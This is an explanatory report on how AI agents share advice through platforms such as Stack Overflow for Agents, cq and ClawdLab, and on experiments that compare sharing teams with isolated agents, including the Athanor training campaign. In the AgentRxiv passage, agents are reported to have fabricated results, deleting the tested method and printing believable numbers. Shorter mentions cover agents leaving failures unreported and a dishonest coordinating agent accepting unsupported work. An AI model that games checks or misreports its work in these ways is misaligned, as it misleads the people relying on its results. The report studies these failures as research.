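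A careful reader should not be very impressed by three successes. Say that 70 per cent of posted fixes are correct, that a correct fix always works, and that a useless one appears to work 80 per cent of the time. After three successes, the probability that the fix is correct is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8³) ≈ 0.82

The three reports have raised the probability that the fix works only from 70 to 82 per cent. If one agent had instead run an automated test that uploaded 20 files, a useless fix would have had a 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, chance of passing. A pass would have raised the probability that the fix works to more than 99 per cent.

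Under these assumptions, one failure would prove the fix wrong, however many successes came before it. In practice a failure is less clear, because the agent may have had a different problem or made the change incorrectly. The agent may also not report the failure. If its upload failed, it might add an automatic retry, see the next upload succeed and report "worked with changes", which credits the time limit with the retry's success. Or it might move on to another idea and never report back.

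Because 80 per cent of uploads succeed even when nobody changes the limit, the post could have about 80 reports of success and 20 of failure after a hundred users. Changing the limit would appear to work for most people, since the reports don't include uploads where it was left unchanged. If another agent then posts the true cause, its post starts with no confirmations, so agents that choose by the number of confirmations will keep choosing the older post and adding to its record. Promising new methods faced a similar disadvantage in the MATLAB contests.

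### Named owners and automated tests

Techstrong TV's interview with Lato contains the main argument for tying agents to people. If an agent behaves badly, others can identify its owner, who has a reputation to lose. This should discourage spam and sabotage, and it gives owners a reason to read drafts before approving them. It also makes fake identities harder to set up. However, a new account has little reputation to lose, and Lato says one is quick to create.

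The developer's blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents. Its Community Wants It Gone* objects that agents can be wrong about their own success. The post points out that AI companies can observe whether code compiles and passes its tests, and it considers a choice between three self-reported outcomes a weaker signal. The upload example supports this objection. All three owners were real people with reputations at stake, and their agents reported exactly what happened. Accountability gives people a reason to be honest, but it does not stop an honest agent from running too weak a test.

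Tests are limited too, because they check only what somebody thought to test. A project's tests may pass even if the advice causes trouble in production. Much of the useful material in a TIL concerns behaviour that no documentation mentions and so no test covers. But the two approaches are compatible. A report could state which test the agent ran, how many times, and what happened before the change. An owner's name would then have another use, because other people could ask the owner for the log.

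Stack Overflow's plan also depends on its human community, which reacted badly to the service. According to the same blog post, the announcement on the company's discussion site had minus 48 votes, and all twelve answers were critical. In the most popular answer, a user asked how the company would make money. Others complained that its terms of service banned AI agents and that the new content did not carry the original site's open licence. Owners who dislike the service have less reason to supervise their agents' contributions to it, though these complaints don't show that the advice will be bad.

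### Other ways to check an answer

Mozilla.ai's service, *cq*, started from the same problem in March 2026. An agent stores what it learns as a short record with a summary, an explanation and a recommended action. The record starts on the agent's own machine with a confidence of 0.5. It can move to a store shared by an organisation and eventually to a public commons, with a person approving each move. Other agents can confirm the record or flag it as wrong or out of date. In the design, a record's confidence begins to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation.

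Under Wilson's plan, an author gains reputation when other agents independently confirm that the advice solved their problem. Stack Overflow rewards the agents that confirm advice. Wilson's rule encourages authors to post advice that works for others, but it also encourages them to arrange false confirmations, so his design gives more weight to confirmations from different organisations. In Mozilla.ai's *Architecture*, three agents from three organisations count for more than 800 agents from two. Readers can also see which families of AI models the confirmations came from, which matters because agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. A good reputation doesn't exempt an author's later records from review.

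These rules would catch an operator with many accounts, but they would not have caught the useless time limit, since three independent owners confirmed it. Human review might not have caught it either. Wilson admits that reviewers provide "legitimacy" but cannot verify the original observation, because they cannot reproduce the conditions in which the agent made it. A shared store of advice can also cause convergence, as a leaderboard can, and Wilson worries that agents will lose variety if they all adopt the same best practices.

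An early outside note, *cq*, listed cq's identity layer, safety filters and fuller trust model as designs only. When Mozilla.ai opened a hosted version, which it describes in *cq exchange*, any agent could read the public commons, but only the company's staff could add to it.

Weidener and colleagues designed two platforms for scientific research in response to Moltbook's failures. In *ClawdLab*, agents join a lab in fixed roles. A scout may only review literature, an analyst may only do analysis and research tasks, and a critic reviews finished work. The principal investigator, also an agent, can do all of these jobs and checks the evidence by calling outside tools, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. If a member files a critique, the lab must resolve it before voting. Only the principal investigator can call the vote. At least half of the active members must take part, and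 there must be at least two votes for or against. A strict majority decides.

Weidener and colleagues argue that an operator gains little by adding fake members, since extra scouts and analysts only do more work and cannot call a vote. But this leaves a lot of power with the principal investigator, which sets the tasks, judges the evidence and decides when to vote. They acknowledge that a dishonest principal investigator could accept unsupported work, and they rely on public logs to expose it. In their example, agents in a lab that looked for errors in protein databases completed literature reviews and combined two of them into a summary within five minutes. They do not report whether the summary was accurate, and they mention no critic in the lab, so the example does not test the part of the design meant to catch mistakes.

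*beach.science* is much looser, since any agent can post an idea or respond to one, and the roles are only suggestions. The developers plan to give computing credits to agents whose work is rigorous, new, reproducible and useful to others. Credits would benefit authors directly, which Stack Overflow's rule does not. However, the plan measures usefulness partly by how much other agents engage with and cite the work. If one operator's agents cite each other, this could bring back the problem with Moltbook's votes.

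| Service | Who may answer | How it checks answers | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow for Agents | Any agent whose owner has an account | Owner's review, moderation, votes and reports from later users | Verifying other agents' posts |
| *cq* | Agents in their own or their organisation's store; only Mozilla.ai staff in the public commons at launch | Human approval and later confirmations, with automatic filters in the design | Advice that others independently confirm (planned) |
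| ClawdLab | Members of a lab, within their roles | Results from outside tools, critiques and a vote | Work that the lab accepts |
| beach.science | Any agent | Responses from other agents, with quality scores planned | Rigorous, new, reproducible and useful work (planned) |

### Missing results

Neither Stack Overflow nor Mozilla.ai appears to have published figures on how often its service's advice works, how many questions receive an answer, or how often a report of success is wrong. Lato told Techstrong TV that the beta had been quite successful and that a live feed on the website shows how many agents are contributing. A count of contributors would indicate interest in the service but would not measure the quality of the advice, and some of those agents belong to the company's staff.

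A few numbers in the design documents are easy to mistake for results. To show how *cq* might work, Wilson made up a warning about a payment service that 847 agents in 312 organisations had confirmed, saving about 12,000 tokens (the small units of text a language model processes) and four minutes of work. Weidener and colleagues reproduce a beach.science page with real counts of 52 agents, 924 hypotheses and 2,206 comments. But the platform was still a prototype without its quality scores, and nobody had established how many of the hypotheses were any good. ClawdLab had admitted only its developers' own agents, so its rules had not yet been tested against an operator with a reason to get round them.

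## Experiments that compare sharing with isolation

None of the platforms described so far ran the same agents with and without access to each other's work. Several research groups have made this comparison on a smaller scale, using agents they control. Most found that agents did better when they shared, but few of the comparisons changed only whether agents shared.

### What a fair comparison needs

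If an agent working alone solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of four such agents working separately succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. A team of four that shares everything and succeeds half the time does much better than one agent, but worse than the four would have done without sharing. To show that sharing helps, a team therefore has to beat the best of an equal number of isolated agents.

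Both groups also need the same AI model and the same total computing. Researchers can count computing in hours, experiments, moves in a game or tokens, and groups equal by one count may be unequal by another. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent ones but also used more tokens and searched more widely. When both groups searched the same ground, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

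Sharing and isolated agents should get the same instructions, except for those about sharing. For example, advice to try something new when stuck could help any agent, so both groups should get it.

### Teams against isolated agents

Park and colleagues come closest to this standard. Their teams consist of identical agents that work on the same task and share a folder containing a message log, a list of the approaches the agents have chosen, a record of scores and a file for negative results. No agent is in charge. Each agent has to start with a different approach and should normally switch to a teammate's only after seeing a clearly better measured result. Even then, it should keep one real difference from the teammate's approach. The researchers wrote these rules to prevent early convergence.

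Their largest experiment used 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, the game-like puzzles used in the ARC Prize contest. An agent receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has between six and ten levels, with a limit on moves per level. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes a game, because stronger models now succeed so often that sharing could improve their results only slightly. They ran 64 solo agents on each game, along with 20 teams of three and 20 teams of five. A team solved a game if any member cleared every level.

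| Agents | Games solved by the best of the isolated agents | Games solved by a team | Isolated agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, and two of those account for about 87 per cent of their advantage over isolated agents. On LP85, none of the 64 solo agents succeeded, but 65 per cent of the teams did. On FT09, the success rate was 40 per cent for the best of five isolated agents and 100 per cent for the teams.

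The figure of 33 isolated agents is uncertain because it rests on very few successes. The published rates imply that only eight of the 1,600 solo runs finished a game, six of them on FT09 and one on each of two other games. If either of those two single successes had been a failure, matching the team of five would have taken all 64 agents. Progress through the levels is better evidence of a general benefit because it does not depend on finishing. On average, teams of five got further than the best of five isolated agents in 18 games and less far in seven, by at most 0.85 of a level.

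The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the isolated agents for the same number of moves per agent. This does not explain their advantage, because isolated agents needed 4.9 times as many tokens as a team of five to reach the same solve rate. Isolated agents did better at small budgets, until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens, because coordination takes effort at the start, before there is much worth sharing.

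Park and colleagues also varied the budget of moves on LP85 and another game, SB26. A single agent with five times the usual budget did far worse than a team of five, so extra moves alone were not enough. But a team that had to split one agent's usual budget did worse than a single agent with all of it. The researchers chose these games because sharing had helped there, which makes the second result a stronger warning against splitting a fixed budget.

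Some of the gain may come from better instructions rather than from sharing. The team prompt tells agents to keep working until time runs out, test every change and switch to a different kind of approach after three attempts without improvement. The paper describes this prompt as an addition for team members and does not mention giving solo agents the same general advice.

The other complication is that the software running the teams stopped an agent that was ahead from making another move until its teammates caught up or dropped out, although it could read and write notes in the meantime. This gave the others time to use what the leader had learned. Agents in a public arena don't have to wait for their rivals in this way.

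### Longer tasks

Park and colleagues also tested teams on two tasks where agents could check a numerical score as often as they liked. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack polyominoes, shapes made of connected squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. The score was the average share of the rectangle that the shapes filled across 70 hidden cases. In the second, agents tried to build the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy.

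| Task and time limit | Runs | Best isolated result | Best team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, 3 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 solo agents, 20 teams of three | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing, 72 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 solo agents, 2 teams of four | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Packing, 72 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 solo agents, 2 teams of four | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Digit recognition, 96 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol (smaller is better) | 4 solo agents, 1 team of four | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

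The three-hour packing test is well balanced, with 60 agents on each side. The longer tests favour isolation, because the 12 solo agents had more attempts between them than the eight agents in teams. Each solo agent also had two processors to itself, while the members of a team had to share two.

But the researchers report only the best run of each kind, which shows what a method can achieve but not how well it usually does. The results vary a lot. A team of three reached 0.945 in three hours, while the better of two larger teams with the same model and far more time reached only 0.910. Park and colleagues attribute this to the small number of long runs. With this much variation, a single team's result on the digit task could also be unusually good or bad.

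The winning digit program is about 20 per cent smaller than the best human solution known to the researchers, which is 2,461 bytes. The researchers made that solution themselves by compressing an existing open-source model for the comparison, so it may not be close to the best that people could do. The winning program classified 9,941 of 10,000 images correctly, one more than it needed to pass, and a few variants just missed the threshold. Because agents could query the hidden test repeatedly, luck may have played a part, as it can on a contest leaderboard. But the solo agents could query the test too, and luck with a few images is unlikely to explain a gap of 1,200 bytes.

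The previous best packing score, 0.894, also came from agents that shared their work. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents separate working copies of the code and a shared folder of past attempts, notes and *skills*, the written procedures that agents also used in ECDSA.Fail. The software regularly reminded the agents to write down what they had learned, and told them to change direction after five attempts without progress.

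Qu and colleagues compared four sharing agents with the best of four independent ones, which is the right kind of control. The sharing agents did better on all three tasks, one of which was packing. Park and colleagues describe the two groups as having equal running time, but the groups may still have used different numbers of tokens or attempts.

### Why agents need to recognise progress

Park and colleagues explain their gains with a simple model in which a task has two steps. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours and two. Working separately, each finishes after six hours. If A shares the first step as soon as it finishes, B can complete the second in two hours, and the task takes three hours in all.

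For any number of agents and steps, let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time agent *i* needs for step *j*. The two completion times are

isolated: minᵢ (Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ)

team: Σⱼ (minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ)

An isolated agent has to complete every step itself, but a team can use whichever agent finishes each step first. This advantage grows with the number of steps. If a task has ten steps, and each takes a lone agent one hour on average, with random and independent times (exponentially distributed, in the paper's model), at least one of five isolated agents will finish within five hours about 15 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent for a team of five.

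These figures assume that the five agents keep searching in different ways after each step. If copying reduces them to two distinct searches, the team's chance falls to 54 per cent. If they all do the same thing, it falls to 3 per cent, which is worse than working separately. The model also assumes that agents can recognise an improvement and transfer it without effort. With only one step, agents have nothing to pass on, so the team has no advantage.

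Park and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, to study what happens when agents cannot easily recognise progress. The official grader runs only after the agents have finished, so until then they have to rely on partial checks. In one task about running a mailing list, for instance, the available check covers subscribing but not unsubscribing or delivering announcements, so an agent could pass it and still be far from a correct solution.

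Teams of two solved 60.7 per cent of these tasks. Pairs of independent agents solved 62.4 per cent, counting a task as solved if either agent succeeded. The difference is three task results over two complete runs of the benchmark, so it is best read as a tie. The large gains seen on the other tasks did not appear on these.

However, the pairs had an advantage because they produced two separate answers and the official grader in effect picked the better one. A user without that grader would have to choose between the answers, while the team delivered only one. A single agent solved 52.5 per cent of the tasks, so a user who had to commit to one answer would have done better with the team, though that would have meant running two agents.

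This experiment is also weak evidence about feedback itself, because the Terminal-Bench tasks differ from the packing task in many other ways. A cleaner test would be to hide the packing score from the agents and check whether sharing still helps. Earlier work offers some support for the role of feedback. Park and colleagues cite studies where agents exchanged opinions without a verifier and gave in to a wrong majority or settled on a compromise between an expert's answer and a worse one.

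Even a numerical score is of little use if readers cannot trust it. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an archive where automated laboratories, each made up of several agents, share papers with one another. The agents sometimes reported invented results. When a program crashed, the component that repaired it could delete the method being tested and leave code that printed believable numbers. The researchers suspect that the automatic scoring of papers made this worse by favouring impressive results. They checked the programs and outputs by hand before reporting any accuracy. An agent reading the archive would need a similar check, or it might build on a method that had never run.

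### When more than the sharing changes

Many of the most striking figures come from comparisons that give the sharing agents more resources. Qu and colleagues report that four agents cut the running time of a small program, known as the kernel task, to 1,103 processor cycles, from the 1,350 that one agent reached after 56 tests. The four agents ran 596 tests. Their result beat the previous record of 1,363, but the comparison with one agent cannot separate the effect of sharing from that of running ten times as many tests.

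The same problem affects the main result from Schmidgall and Moor. They asked their laboratories to find better ways of prompting a small language model to solve 500 mathematics problems. The model got 70.2 per cent right without help. One laboratory raised this to 78.2 per cent after writing 40 papers, and three laboratories that read each other's papers reached 79.8 per cent. But the three together wrote 120 papers and cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory.

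A less prominent figure in the paper allows a fairer comparison. The three sharing laboratories averaged 78.7 per cent, and three additional laboratories, apparently working alone, averaged 77.4 per cent. The difference is about six or seven problems out of 500. A gap this small could easily be chance, because there were so few laboratories and each one's score was the best of many methods tried on the same problems.

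In other studies, the sharing agents belong to a different system. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes nine agents, of which three analyse results and propose experiments and six run them. The agents discuss proposals on a forum before using any computing power on them, form teams around promising directions, and keep a shared copy of the best program and a list of dead ends. When a team stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and may reorganise.

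The researchers compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, Karpathy's single-agent loop, using the same model and the same amount of computing for experiments. On 24 biomedical tasks, AutoScientists did better than 74 per cent of human entries on average, and Autoresearch did better than 66 per cent. The standard errors are 6 and 7 points, so the overall difference is uncertain. On Karpathy's own task of training a small language model, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took Autoresearch 65.

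In a further test, both systems started from the best program AutoScientists had found. AutoScientists made seven more improvements, while Autoresearch made none in 100 experiments. Since both began with the same program, a better starting point cannot explain this result. It could still be due to how the nine agents divided the work, criticised proposals, or repeated close results before accepting them. The nine agents probably also used more tokens, because both systems had the same budget of experiments and the agents' discussions were not counted in it.

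An ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes, measures the effect of sharing more directly. In Gao and colleagues' ablation, isolated agents reached 0.9833 bits per byte in 50 experiments, while the full system reached 0.9777 in 71 (lower is better). But the isolated version also had a smaller roster of agents and ran fewer experiments. All three differences favour the full system, so the gap of 0.0056 is better seen as an upper estimate of what sharing contributed in that test.

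In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from a human community. They collected 12,951 discussions and 15,733 pieces of shared code from 75 past Kaggle contests, keeping only material that contestants could have seen before the deadline. One agent in their system selects material from this collection, another analyses it, and a third proposes ideas. Several coding agents then try the ideas in parallel, and successful programs join the collection for the next round.

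CoMind won a medal in 36 per cent of the contests and the next best system in 34 per cent, a difference of about one contest. The figures for the other systems came from a public leaderboard. Those systems had a different design, and many used different AI models, so this ranking cannot show how much the community's posts helped. A direct test would run CoMind twice, once with the posts and once without.

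### Better solutions, known failures and advice

An agent can benefit from others in at least three ways: it can build on a better solution, avoid approaches that have already failed, or apply advice, such as an idea or an explanation, to its own work. The distinction matters for arena design because a leaderboard with open code provides the first benefit automatically, while the other two depend on what participants choose to write.

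The experiments by Park and colleagues varied access to code, failures and suggestions together. Team members could read all three from each other, while the isolated agents had none of them.

The ablation by Gao and colleagues includes a middle condition that is better suited to separating the effect of communication from that of a better starting point. In it, agents could not talk to each other but still inherited the best program. Comparing these agents with fully isolated ones tests the value of the better starting point, and comparing them with the full system tests what communication adds once all agents have it. The gap of 0.0056 between the full system and full isolation combines both effects.

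Qu and colleagues took away one agent's notes and skills, so it could no longer write down lessons for later use. Its result on the kernel task worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601, and it also did worse on packing and on a scheduling task. This is good evidence that written lessons are useful, even though the notes mixed warnings about failures with positive advice. But the agent had been reading its own notes. Another agent's notes might be more useful, because they contain things the reader has not tried, or less useful, because the reader lacks the context.

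The first experiment by Schmidgall and Moor has the same limitation. In the run that reached 78.2 per cent, the laboratory read five of its own earlier papers before each new project. Without them, progress stopped between 73.4 and 73.8 per cent. The papers described methods, gave results and explained both, so they could have helped in any of the three ways. With or without these papers, the laboratory could still search the human scientific literature.

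The best figures on inheritance between agents come from the four-agent runs by Qu and colleagues. On the kernel task, 36 per cent of attempts started from another agent's code. These attempts set a new record 17 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for all attempts, and they produced 66 per cent of the records. This suggests that borrowing was productive, but agents chose what to borrow. They would naturally pick the best code available, and an attempt that starts near the record is more likely to beat it, whoever wrote the code.

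On packing, agents borrowed each other's code in only 12 per cent of attempts, but they referred to notes or skills from others in 87 per cent of rounds. Shared advice may therefore matter more on some tasks and shared code on others, although a reference to advice does not prove that it helped.

The record packing run by Park and colleagues contains an unusually clear example of advice. Two agents had been placing each piece as low as possible, which left gaps that later pieces could not fill. One of them suggested choosing positions where a piece touches as many others as possible. Its own program for this was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent read the message but not the code, wrote its own version and raised the score to nearly 0.87. It then found a way to test every orientation of each piece within the time limit, which took the score past 0.90. A third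 agent added a bonus for touching the walls of the rectangle, and later refinements brought the score to 0.945.

The description of the idea helped, whereas inheriting the first agent's program would have been of little use because it was barely better than the old ones. But advice alone was not enough. Other teams considered the same thorough search and could not make it fast enough, and the best solo agent also tried placing pieces by contact without getting as far. The researchers reconstructed these events with help from an AI model and looked for them in their most successful run, so the example shows that advice can lead to a breakthrough but not how often it does.

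In the digit task, an agent used a teammate's work differently, by combining part of it with its own. One agent found a compact design that applied the same set of filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. The agents then improved different parts of it. Late in the run, the agent that had found the design was working on a version of 1,993 bytes, when the team's smallest was 1,970. It combined its version with a part a teammate had developed and reached 1,959 bytes. A leaderboard that showed only the best program would have hidden the 1,993-byte version, which contained a saving that the best program lacked.

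Evidence that agents benefit from knowing about past failures is the thinnest. AutoScientists has a list of dead ends, the teams in Park and colleagues' experiments had a file for negative results, and the packing agents in CORAL kept a folder of designs that had never worked. Agents may well save time by reading such records, but none of the comparisons described here removes only the record of failures.

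### Agents with no reason to compete

Most of these experiments used teams with one shared result, so they cannot show how much rivals would share or gain. Park and colleagues gave each team the score of its best member and prompted every agent to publish its findings with the evidence. They also told agents not to write messages just to make others copy them. The instructions in CORAL describe the other agents as colleagues and call for each agent to contribute what it learns.

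CoMind is a partial exception, because the people who wrote its source material were competing with each other. Li and colleagues also entered it in eight ongoing contests, where it beat 92.6 per cent of human competitors on average. It could learn from code that its rivals had made public, but not from anything they kept private until the contest ended.

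## One long campaign: how four agents copied and converged

The four agents in the *Athanor* campaign were also a team with one shared result, but they did not know this for almost 16 hours. When the campaign's operator told them, they began exchanging work within minutes. The record, published in October 2026, includes their notes, transcripts and saved models, which show how ideas passed from one agent to another and that all four settled on one recipe.

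The agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, spent 104 hours training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that had learned to predict text but could not yet follow instructions or solve problems well. Each agent had a server with eight graphics processors and could read its teammates' files and results and fetch their *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. The researchers gave the agents a one-sentence goal, to raise the model's score on a set of development tests as high as possible, and no advice. The agents could use 447 public datasets but no other AI model as a teacher.

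The development tests covered mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks. The model's average score on them rose from 15.9 to 67.3. On a second set of tests, which covered the same abilities with different questions and which the agents did not know existed, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The model's developer had released its own instruction-trained version, which scored 66.5 and 47.9, too close to tell apart from the agents' model. The campaign cost about $11,800. (The scores below come from the tests as the agents saw them, which allowed shorter answers and gave the final model 66.1.)

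### The message at hour 15.8

Each agent was to submit one model, and the model with the best development score would count as the team's result. The researchers set this rule before the start but left it out of the agents' instructions. In the first 15.8 hours, the agents read each other's files 37 times but wrote no notes for their teammates and fetched no checkpoints.

Then the operator told them that the team's submission would count. Fifty-six seconds later, one agent fetched a teammate's checkpoint, and within minutes each agent had written its first note for the others. By the end of the campaign, they had fetched 57 checkpoints from each other and saved 160 versions of their shared notes.

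The message only told the agents whose success counted and gave them no new tools or access, so the change suggests that agents share more when they know a teammate's gain is also their own. If so, the stated goal matters a lot in an arena, where the leaderboard ranks each agent separately.

But nothing in the original goal had set the agents against each other. They may have kept to themselves because they had no reason to think about teammates, in which case any message that mentioned the team might have worked. An agent's first full round of training also took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours, so there was little to fetch for much of the early period. Two checkpoints that Agent 4 took right after the message dated from hours 14.1 and 15.5, so some sharing might have begun that day without any message.

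The first transfer came 56 seconds after the message, so the message almost certainly triggered it, but it is unclear whether the agents were responding to the new goal or to a reminder. The change also happened only once. All four agents received the message together and could then react to each other's notes, so their behaviour counts as one observation. To isolate the effect of the goal, researchers would have to repeat the campaign with different messages sent at different hours. One message could just remind the agents that they can fetch checkpoints.

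### From one agent's diagnosis to a common method

The best-documented exchange began with a fault in Agent 3's first model, which scored 49.7 at hour 10. Many of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit, so the agent examined them one test at a time. In code, 331 of the 351 cut-off answers repeated the same text until they reached the limit. In mathematics, only 46 of 486 did so, and most of the others were just long.

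Agent 3 tried to fix the loops with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each practice problem, and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. After 25 training steps, the model was looping as much as before.

The agent found the reason by comparing practice with the tests. During practice the model picked each next word partly at random, which usually kept it out of loops. Five of the six tests used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. Practice therefore rarely produced the loops that training needed to discourage.

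Agent 3 wrote a new practice program that had a one-in-four chance of generating each answer greedily. Suppose three randomly generated answers to a problem are correct and score 1, while a greedy one loops and scores 0. The looping answer is below the average of 0.75, so training now makes it less likely. After 20 steps, the number of loops in a small set of check answers fell from 86 to 18. After 40 steps, the model's full score was 57.3. Some of this gain may have come from the practice problems, which the agent had rebuilt at the same time.

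Agent 3 first used the method at hour 12.9. The other three took it up between hours 16 and 18.4, all after the operator's message. Agent 1 applied it to a model of its own for 25 steps, and the score rose from 52.2 to 56.5. This is a useful second trial on a different model, although 25 more steps of the old method might also have raised the score a little.

Agent 1 thanked Agent 3 in its notes, and Agent 4's notes also named Agent 3 as the source. Agent 2 later copied another of Agent 3's programs and named the source in its own script. These credits helped the researchers because the system automatically recorded which checkpoint came from which, but not where ideas came from. They are weak evidence about how agents treat rivals, since no agent here could lose a place on a leaderboard by crediting another.

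### Merging the agents' models

Fetching checkpoints also let the agents combine their models directly. Models trained from the same base have matching sets of weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, so an agent can average two models weight by weight. At hour 21, Agent 4 averaged two teammates' models that each scored about 57, and the result scored 59.95. From then on, every new best model was either a merge of several agents' work or trained from such a merge.

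| Stage of the winning model | What the agents did | Best score among its ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained on worked answers from public datasets | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Used practice problems marked by a program, with some greedy answers | 61.7 |
| Merging | Averaged several agents' models and exaggerated the result's difference from the base | 65.5 |
| Self-distillation | Trained merged models on short, correct answers that the team's models had written, then averaged the results | 66.1 |

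The agents also built on each other's work at the merging stage. Agent 3 took an average that Agent 4 had made and moved its weights a further 20 per cent away from the base model. About an hour later, Agent 4 tried the same idea on newer models, writing that it was not duplicating Agent 3's runs, and got the score of 65.5.

Combining several agents' training raised the score from 61.7 to 65.5, but the researchers cannot say how much the team added because they ran no campaign without sharing. The 61.7 score already includes some help, since Agent 4 had trained that model with Agent 3's greedy practice answers. One agent working alone could also have trained several models and averaged them.

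Agent 4 concluded from the hour-21 merge that averaging worked best with equally strong models from different lineages, and it advised its teammates to keep their models different. But each merge made the models more alike. The hour-21 merge scored about 2.7 points higher than the better of its two parents. A later merge gained 0.6 points, and the last, which became the team's submission, produced no measurable gain. By then most of the models were closely related, and 28 of the 32 checkpoints evaluated after hour 84 contained training by all four agents. Loss of variety is a likely reason for the shrinking gains, though gains often shrink as scores rise, and differences of less than a point could be noise.

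### One main source of data

The agents had narrowed their choice of data long before they merged anything. Within the first hour, each agent picked AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long worked solutions written by a stronger model, as its main source. The collection supplied 76 to 87 per cent of the public-data rows in every agent's first training mixture. Over the whole campaign, the agents looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets and used 27. No agent compared this collection with another while keeping everything else the same.

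Agent 3 noticed the problem at hour 36 and trained a new model from the base on different data, hoping to make later merges more varied. Ten hours later the new model was stuck at about 55, while the team's best was near 62. When Agent 3 mixed one third of it into a stronger model, the logic score fell from 53.8 to 44.6, and the agent dropped the new model. The team also dropped a second alternative, trained on shorter solutions, after it too scored lower.

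The comparison put the new model at a disadvantage. Agent 3's original model had scored only 49.7 after ten hours, and the team's best at hour 46 had benefited from much more work by several agents. As in the MATLAB contests, a new approach had to compete with one that many participants had already refined. But Agent 3 now knew how to prevent loops, so the new model should have improved faster than the first.

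Nobody knows how much, if at all, the narrow choice of data hurt the team's results, since the collection may have been the best one available. But progress did slow. The team passed 60 within the first day, and the last six points took about three more days and $8,000. In the last two days, the agents added no new training data to the winning model's lineage and relied on merging and on the models' own answers.

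Training a model on its own answers cannot teach it something it almost never does. The team's models were weak on large logic puzzles, partly because their solutions were too long. At hour 95, Agent 1 looked for shorter solutions to train on. The models had solved 157 puzzles of one large size, but only three had a correct solution under 8,000 tokens, so the agent dropped the idea. The final model scored 63 on logic, compared with 80 for the developer's version.

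The agents often checked the format, length and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether its answers were right. One agent noticed that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter, but never ran it. If their main source contained a systematic error, all four would probably have trained on it, and averaging their models would not have removed the error.

Other groups of agents have narrowed their search in a similar way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tracks the kinds of methods that agents proposed in ten runs, each on a different fault in AI behaviour. In most runs the agents settled on one kind partway through, but in three they kept exploring to the end. On average, the runs had reached about four-fifths of their final score before the agents converged, so convergence may have been a sensible way to finish the work.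 The Athanor agents, by contrast, chose their main dataset before they had any results.

### Agents that make the same choice without copying

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of agents making the same choice when they had little or no chance to copy. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. The story title is stronger evidence because agents in one run would not normally see stories from another.

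According to Anthropic, agents differ in only three ways: the underlying model, the software around it, and its context, meaning the text it is processing, including its instructions. If all three are similar, agents will often act alike, even with a huge number of options. The Athanor agents had the same model, software, goal and starting files, so it isn't surprising that they chose the same dataset.

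Agents that act alike can repeat each other's failures or overload a shared system. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that could compile themselves. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

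Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real-world use, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. This should apply to public arenas, where operators choose their own models and write their own instructions. But the entrants read the same problem statement and see the same leaderboard, and Anthropic expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

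### Idea basins and a way out

Identical agents can also end up with different results. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on each of several long tasks, with no contact between the runs. On one programming task, the final scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the weaker runs did not catch up even with a lot of extra computing.

To find out whether the runs were trying different methods, Cai and colleagues had a language model describe each submitted program's method in plain language. The same model then judged which of two programs was more like a third. The researchers used thousands of these judgments to draw a map that placed similar programs close together. The map matched 85 per cent of the judgments they had held back for testing, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each run mostly stayed in one region of the map, which the researchers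 call an *idea basin*, and the eight runs on this task settled in five basins.

This may be compatible with Anthropic's results, because the map shows only how similar the programs are relative to each other. Five basins could all lie within the small range of methods this model tends to produce. Agents could also share a strong first preference, such as a well-known dataset, and still diverge later because of small accidents in their work.

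Cai and colleagues propose a remedy that combines forking and flushing. *Forking* copies an agent's working files several times and continues a separate branch from each copy. *Flushing* clears the conversation history but keeps the files, so that a branch can build on the work without following the old line of reasoning. Their method starts with four agents working from scratch and continues with the one that scores highest. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, it forks the leader into four branches with empty histories. Each branch gets about 6 per cent of the budget, and the best one becomes the new leader.

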